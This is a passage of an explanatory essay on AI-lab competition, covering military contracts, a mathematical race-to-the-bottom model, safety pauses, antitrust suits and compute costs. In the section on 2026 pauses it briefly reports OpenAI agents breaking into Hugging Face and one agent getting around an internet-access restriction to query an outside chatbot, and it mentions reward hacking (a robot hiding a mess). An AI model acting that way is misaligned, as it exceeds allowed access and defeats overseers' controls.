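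By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. They rejected the distinction between analysing images and attacking people, since the military could use the same analysis to choose targets. About a dozen employees resigned in protest. Supporters of the contract argued that better analysis might reduce mistakes and save civilians, and that a democracy's armed forces should have access to the best technology.

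On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published the company's AI principles. They listed seven aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not build: weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

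The staff won because Google needed its AI researchers, who could easily find jobs elsewhere, and the contract was small. The Intercept reported that Google's sales staff hoped the contract would eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of Google's 2017 revenue. Google had taken the work despite its stated purpose, and it wrote the prohibitions only after employees objected.

By the mid-2020s Google's staff had less influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to *Time*, but Google did not end them. When Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by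 saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights.

OpenAI and Meta changed their rules on military use before Google did. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it still prohibited using its products to develop weapons. That November, Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The three companies had described their purposes quite differently, but they all loosened their limits within about 13 months. All three had the same customer and faced the same argument about competition with China.

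Anthropic and OpenAI both say they exist to benefit humanity, yet in 2026 only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Their stated purposes would therefore not have been enough to predict which of them would refuse, though a purpose can still affect what a lab does.

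## Does rivalry make labs less careful?

Rivalry gives a lab a reason to be less careful, and that reason grows stronger as its rivals get closer and as it trusts them less. The record of the leading labs fits this fairly well. In the 2010s, when they had little to sell, they did safety research together, and OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safer project came close to AGI first. After ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, some labs rushed products out, and OpenAI and Anthropic later made safety commitments depend on what competitors did. But rivalry has not ruled out caution, since both companies delayed work on their most advanced models in 2026 although no law required it.

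### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to create powerful AI. It came out three months before Google bought DeepMind and two years before OpenAI existed, so it does not describe how those labs later behaved.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

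A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. To find the safety level the teams choose, suppose they have all picked the same level, *s*, and one team considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε.

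1. Lowering safety by ε adds ε to the team's score, as if its capability now lay between ε and μ + ε. The team has given up a sliver of possible values at the bottom, where it would almost certainly have lost, and gained an equal sliver at the top, where nobody can beat it. Each sliver has a probability of ε/μ, so the team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected benefit of the cut is *se* × ε/μ.
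3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. If it does, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*.
4. The team gains nothing by changing its safety level when the benefit equals the cost. That happens when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety cannot be higher than 1, so the teams choose 1 or μ/(*ne*), whichever is smaller. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

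With μ = 1, two hostile teams (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five hostile teams choose 0.2, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Two milder rivals, with *e* = 0.5, choose complete safety.

Both hostile teams would prefer an outcome in which they both chose complete safety. At a safety level of 0.5, each team wins half the time and half of those wins are successes, so each can expect a payoff of 0.25. With complete safety, each would still win half the time and could expect 0.5. Neither team can bring about that outcome alone, and a team that chose complete safety while the other stayed at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

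The model also supports the main objection to founding OpenAI. Going from two hostile teams to three lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.33, unless the new team also makes the others less hostile.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In one of two further versions they worked out, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team cuts its precautions heavily, hoping that the others are even weaker.

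In the other version, every team knows all the capabilities, and only the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken. A leader 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

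The table gives the risk of disaster in some examples, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A higher μ means skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less, so the last row is safer than the first. Information is most harmful in the third row, where two mild rivals would be completely safe if they didn't know where they stood, but take large risks once they do.

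This does not mean that labs should keep secrets from one another. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they have no need to check whether a rival is keeping its word. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because a firm is less willing to wait if its rival might be moving ahead in secret. Labs do have such secrets, and another recent model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), assumes that others can see a firm's internal systems only after a delay.

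### What the model leaves out

The model has no customers, courts or regulators. One team wins everything, and each team chooses its safety level once and judges the risks correctly. Real labs release new systems every few months, and a lab that comes second can still make a lot of money. Labs can also watch how a rival behaves and respond next time, which should make cooperation easier. But a lab that underestimates the danger will take less care than the model predicts.

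The model also assumes that safety slows a lab by a fixed amount. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that safety researchers need time to study AI at each level of capability. By this argument, racing is harmful even if no lab skips any tests, because researchers learn less at each level when labs move through the levels faster.

Some experimental evidence supports the model's basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players risked very little compared with a real company, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

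One way to reduce the pressure is to make winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profit. OpenAI's profit caps worked in a similar way until it removed them in 2025.

### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accepted that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, but argued that labs could avoid it. All three worked at OpenAI, which gave them inside knowledge and a reason to think well of AI companies. They described the race as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of care, while still competing over everything else.

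Whether a lab is careful depends partly on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lab gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, the careful lab gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. A lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 10*p* from being careful and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from being careless, so care is the better choice if *p* is more than two-thirds.

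How much trust the labs need depends on the rewards. If fines lower the value of exploiting a careful rival from 8 to 6, a lab needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will be careful. If a large prize for being first raises that value to 12, even complete trust is not enough to make a lab careful. Labs are also more likely to cooperate if they would gain more from mutual care, lose less by being careful alone, or suffer more when everyone is careless.

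Askell and colleagues argued that drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. All three are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

They also compared self-regulation in two industries. American nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants, and it has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute works with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

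Their argument for optimism relies on repeated dealings, because a lab that expects to deal with its rival again has a reason to keep its word. If AI improved very suddenly, the final stretch might be a one-time contest. They also acknowledge that being first may matter less than people assume, since later companies can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. In that case, labs would feel less pressure to cut corners.

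### The danger of race talk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were concerned about both AI competition and the way people talked about it. They argued that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict between countries. They wanted researchers to look for descriptions that encouraged cooperation instead.

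Talk of an "AGI dictatorship" in OpenAI's early emails could raise enmity (*e* in the 2013 model) by making a rival's victory seem intolerable. Musk's preference for overestimating competitors carried a similar risk, because in the model a lab that believes its rivals are closer than they are will take less care than its actual position allows.

The same problem arises between countries. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the perception of a race could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems, which it considered a greater danger than falling behind. Companies have since had commercial reasons to encourage that perception. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used that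 idea to argue against safety regulation.

Avoiding the word "race" would not have removed the competition. Google and OpenAI wanted the same researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged both kinds of rivalry. Their advice is most useful where the facts are uncertain, because people who already think they are in a race are likely to assume the worst about what a rival is doing.

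### Cooperation before ChatGPT

The labs worked together on safety in the years when OpenAI's leaders were most worried about DeepMind. In June 2016 researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, was one of its lead authors. The paper turned broad worries about AI into five research problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The other three problems were how to supervise a robot without checking everything it does, how to let it experiment without causing damage, and how to make it behave sensibly in unfamiliar places.

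A year later OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Paul Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, wrote it with colleagues including Legg. They wanted to train an AI to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the AI then practised to get high scores from that network. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

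The paper is good evidence that rival labs can cooperate. It came out in June 2017, a month before Sutskever compared OpenAI's supply of GPUs with Google's. But neither lab gave up much. Both could use the method they published, the work delayed no product, and their researchers got credit for it.

OpenAI later used the same method, training on human comparisons, to teach language models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. The two labs' joint safety research thus contributed to the product that intensified their rivalry. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include this effect.

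The Partnership on AI required even less of its members. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it in September 2016 to discuss good practice, and OpenAI joined the following year. It could publish recommendations but could not inspect or penalise labs, so it could not have stopped a company that wanted to release something unsafe. It may have helped people at competing companies get to know and trust one another.

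OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, made a much more demanding promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years.

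If labs believed such a promise, it would address two of the dangers in the 2013 model. OpenAI would no longer treat a careful rival's victory as a loss, which would lower *e*, and two teams would become one. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended encouraging teams to merge.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, was careful enough and was close enough to AGI for the promise to apply. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, the company most likely to build AGI first, so they might never have accepted that the condition was met. DeepMind, for its part, made no similar public commitment to assist OpenAI.

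OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after its directors had dismissed Altman. Sutskever later testified that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, but that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. The board was responding to a leadership crisis, and there was no sign that either lab was about to build AGI. Still, the talks suggest that assisting a rival would be hard to arrange quickly. By then OpenAI's investors and employees would have had a lot to lose.

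### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Mallaby, it hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Mallaby's book relies on Hassabis, whose lab lost ground because of ChatGPT, so it is not the most neutral source on OpenAI's motives. But the part about a rumour is fairly well supported, because Hao and Charlie Warzel had already reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that talk of an Anthropic chatbot prompted OpenAI's leaders to bring out their own.

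Anthropic had trained a chatbot, an early version of Claude, that summer but decided not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. Askell and colleagues considered this situation, in which one lab holds back and another does not, dangerous for cooperation. OpenAI got the publicity and the users, and any lab deciding whether to hold back its next product could see that Anthropic had missed out on both.

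The episode also shows a weakness in the argument that ignorance makes races safer. OpenAI's leaders did not know what Anthropic planned, and they apparently relied on a rumour that made the race seem closer than it was. If Anthropic had been able to convince them that it was waiting, OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry.

It is harder to say that OpenAI was reckless with ChatGPT itself, because the model behind it was an improved version of ones OpenAI had been selling access to for some time. OpenAI's caution also varied by product. It finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release.

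The release had a clearer effect on Google, which had kept its earlier chatbots from the public when no competitor was threatening its business. In February 2023 it announced Bard, which it presented as an experiment with limited access at first. Google's own advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake about a telescope. Bloomberg reported that April that staff testing Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation in which her team judged it unready. The manager said she had passed the evaluation to senior leaders and that the decision to launch was not hers alone. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for a gradual approach "crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, and Hassabis told him a few months later, "This is wartime."

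Google's review process still existed when it launched Bard. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they lose influence over decisions as competition increases. The study relies on public documents and reports of disputes at four companies, so it cannot show that competition caused the loss of influence, but it identifies a plausible way for a lab to become less careful without changing its published principles.

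Competition also affected OpenAI's later releases. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but if several labs adopted the same rule, a single careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

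### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic made a similar change to a stronger promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

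The new condition closely resembles the 2013 model's result for the case where everyone knows all the capabilities, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone. But the old promise was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. The new one lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when danger is greatest in the model.

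OpenAI's pauses that year followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

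These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about racing, because OpenAI accepted real delays while its competitors kept working. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because OpenAI stopped after its systems had got out of control, when it also faced political and legal trouble if it carried on as before.

Meanwhile, staff and executives were asking for a general slowdown. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that all four of the biggest labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours of the start of this exchange.

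On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls. The accord was voluntary, so signing it did not by itself require them to do anything. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there was still no new law and no real enforcement by the end of November.

Anthropic then delayed training its next top model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the main training would not begin until January, at least six weeks later than planned. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted the model's safeguards and behaviour to meet a higher standard first. It had moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related tasks, and was moving more than 100 other employees.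 He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

The delay is the best recent example of a lab slowing down before an accident forced it to. In February, Anthropic had dropped its firm promise to pause, but it still chose to pause nine months later. However, six weeks is short, and Anthropic continued smaller research projects that Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. Waiting was probably also less risky because OpenAI had recently paused and shelved a model. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it.

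Amodei did not want to rely on such decisions. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the labs. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The pause would guarantee safety researchers some time with each model that they would otherwise lose because of racing. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

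David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while businesses making many small models could not. Sacks has a point about small companies, and a law could address it by covering only the most powerful systems. But some small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and modify them, so an exemption based on size alone would leave some dangerous models uncovered.

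For now, the labs mostly check themselves. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aimed to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Independent auditors could help labs trust one another by giving each some evidence that the others were being careful. But the accord isn't backed by a regulator that can impose penalties, and such backing was probably one of the strengths of self-regulation in nuclear power.

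### Antitrust law

A lab that wants its rivals to slow down with it also has a legal problem. The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to delay its own product, but if several companies agree to delay theirs, customers may get less for their money, and a court might treat the agreement like any other restriction on output.

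On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to make progress slower than it would have been under competition, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In November, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

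The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Publicly praising a competitor's essay is not obviously one, and the companies did not announce a common date or limit for their models. If they had, they could not safely have relied on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

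Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation, even when that cooperation would turn out to be legal. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. The uncertainty has since grown, because the government's general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors also stopped applying in 2024.

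Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. Labs can test one another's models, report accidents and share safety methods without agreeing to sell less. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, though they have published few details of how. Antitrust law also cannot explain why labs hurried individual products such as Bard, because Google could have delayed Bard on its own.

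A joint pause is harder to arrange, and the companies have a good reason to want the government involved in one. Amodei suggested in September that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to keep prices up or new competitors out. A law requiring every lab to wait would make a private agreement unnecessary. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for such a law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

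## Why did a few well-funded labs with public-interest missions stay in the lead?

The best explanation for why so few labs led AI in both the 2010s and the 2020s is that computing became so expensive that only labs with very rich owners or partners could keep up. Most of these labs also said they were working for humanity, which the expense does not explain. Their missions lasted largely because researchers who had stopped trusting one leading lab left to start another, and took its know-how and much of its language with them.

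The membership of the leading group changed more than its size. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of company research, describes a varied field in which Google, OpenAI and Meta were ahead on the most important measures. Three years later, Anthropic had overtaken Meta. The leaders still belonged to large technology companies or relied on them for money and computers, and they still described their missions as benefiting everyone. Anthropic's founding certificate, for instance, commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

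### Which labs merged or declined

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two labs had been training large language models separately and competing for the same chips. Pichai said that combining them would speed up Google's progress. Google probably also ended the rivalry because even it had little reason to pay for two sets of giant models. Hassabis took charge of the merged lab, and Jeff Dean, one of Brain's founders, became Google's chief scientist. The lab's main project was Gemini, which Google released that December. By the end of 2025 Gemini was good enough to cause a "code red" at OpenAI, according to Axios.

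Baidu's Silicon Valley lab lost its standing earlier. Amodei had left for Google, and Ng resigned in March 2017. Baidu kept working on AI and released a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba later attracted more attention.

Facebook's lab lost influence inside the company. Its researchers made the first Llama language model, published in February 2023. That month Zuckerberg set up a separate product group for generative AI, which took over the later versions. In 2025 he put a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Meta then cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them in the old lab, and LeCun left to start his own company. Meta declined even though it had about as much money and computing power as any competitor, so money alone doesn't explain which labs stayed in the lead.

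### The cost of computing

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), arguing that organisations accommodate whoever controls what they need to survive. This influence is stronger when the resource is vital, when its owner can freely decide who gets it, and when few others supply it. Large clusters of AI chips meet all three conditions. If the theory applies, labs without a supplier should fall behind, and labs with one should adapt to its wishes.

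In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested whether deep learning had favoured institutions with more computing power. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as mobile computing and software engineering. The ImageNet result of 2012 suddenly made GPUs important in AI but had little effect on the other subjects.

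A simple comparison of AI papers before and after 2012 would have proved little, since companies might have been publishing more in every subject. Ahmed and Wahed therefore estimated what would have happened at each AI conference without deep learning. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Find the mixture of non-AI conferences that best matches the AI conference's record before 2012.
2. Follow the same mixture after 2012, to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conference anyway.
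3. Subtract that estimate from the real number.

The table gives the average difference per conference per year. The middle column counts every paper with at least one author from the group. The last column divides the credit for each paper among its authors.

| Group | Change in papers | Change with credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of the world's largest technology firms | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
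| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (could be chance) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Large technology firms and the top 50 universities gained on both counts, partly by working together. Companies published 41 more papers a year per conference with universities, but only 8 more on their own. The increase in joint papers was about six times as large with top-50 universities as with universities ranked 301 to 500.

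As a check, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the comparison with a false breakthrough date of 2009, and again with software engineering conferences. They found no effect in either case, which makes it more likely that deep learning caused the shift. It is harder to say that computing was the reason, because the same firms and universities also had more data and could pay higher salaries. The losses are also measured against an estimate, so a university in the lower groups may have published more AI papers than before and still count as losing ground.

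Companies account for a larger share of large AI models than of research papers. A 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and MIT researcher Neil Thompson, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Across 20 standard AI tests, companies, alone or with universities, had the best model 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of those released in 2024.

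Costs have kept rising. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, cost $35 million. In April 2024 Amodei said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

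### What the cloud companies got

Independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic got most of their computing power through partnerships with companies that rent out data centres. The American competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three of these deals. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gives the publicly reported sums in the first three rows below. The last row shows a later deal, from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

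| Partnership | Investment in the lab | Cloud services the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion |

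The FTC's staff call this "circular spending" because much of the investment comes back to the cloud company as sales. On these figures, Google would sell Anthropic more than it had invested, though it would have to pay for the machines and electricity. The cloud companies also took little risk. One noted in its documents that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the same computers to others or use them itself. A lab without such a partnership had to raise the money for computers first.

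Microsoft's 2025 deal with Anthropic changed how much of the lab's computing bill the investment could cover. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, up to $10 billion. Even if both invested the full amount, Anthropic would have to find the other half of the $30 billion bill from customers or other investors.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies some influence. At least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions, and at least one barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it. Some companies placed engineers inside each other's teams. These terms mainly affect how a lab sells its models. Pressure on safety is more likely to be indirect, because a lab that has promised to buy billions of dollars of computing needs products that will pay for it.

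The FTC's staff studied only three partnerships, used company documents up to September 2024, and did not assess whether the deals were legal or harmed competition. Britain's competition authority reviewed the same three and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation.

The cloud companies did not take the lead, even though the FTC notes that all three develop their own AI models. One of them described its partnership internally as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Executives at one company also agreed that it did not make sense to pay for both a partner's models and their own. Microsoft and Amazon had far more computers than the labs they funded, but too few people who knew how to use them to build leading models.

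The labs therefore had some bargaining power. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic came without votes. Labs can also depend less on any one supplier by adding others, which Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts they will try to do. Anthropic now buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2025 OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply it.

A leading lab doesn't always need a cloud company either. Musk's xAI built its own large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with money from investors and lenders. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, which had bought thousands of GPUs before America restricted their export. DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model behind its success in January 2025. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but DeepSeek still came close to the leaders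 for much less than they had spent. Cost keeps most organisations out, but a rich founder can replace a cloud partner, and a skilled lab needs less money to follow the leaders than they needed to go first.

### Imitation and shared staff

The leading labs grew very alike, which their backers' wealth does not explain. In a 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this kind of convergence "institutional isomorphism". They thought that organisations in one field become similar because governments and funders force them to meet the same demands, managers who are unsure what works copy whoever seems successful, and professionals who trained or worked together bring the same habits to different employers.

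There are plenty of examples of all three among AI labs. Two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control, and investors made it drop its profit caps. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Google, Anthropic, Baidu, Meta and xAI had brought out chatbots. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and similar policies followed from OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

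People also carried ideas from lab to lab. Amodei had worked at Baidu, Google Brain and OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. Christiano helped OpenAI and DeepMind write their joint safety paper in 2017. He became one of the first trustees overseeing Anthropic in 2023, and agreed to join the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026.

The labs even describe their goal in similar terms. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares company definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work", and Google defines it as AI at least as capable as people "at most cognitive tasks". Both definitions measure AI against people, but Fletcher and Khan argue that each company's wording also suits its business. They cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Such an agreement gives each company a financial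 reason to prefer a definition that favours it.

Imitation cannot explain why there are so few leaders, because anyone can try to copy a successful lab and most who do remain small. Important, lasting differences between labs under the same pressures also count against the theory. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status the next year, while OpenAI adopted it in 2025. Google DeepMind still has no independent board. The labs have copied one another's products and safety policies much more readily than arrangements that limit their owners' control.

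### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

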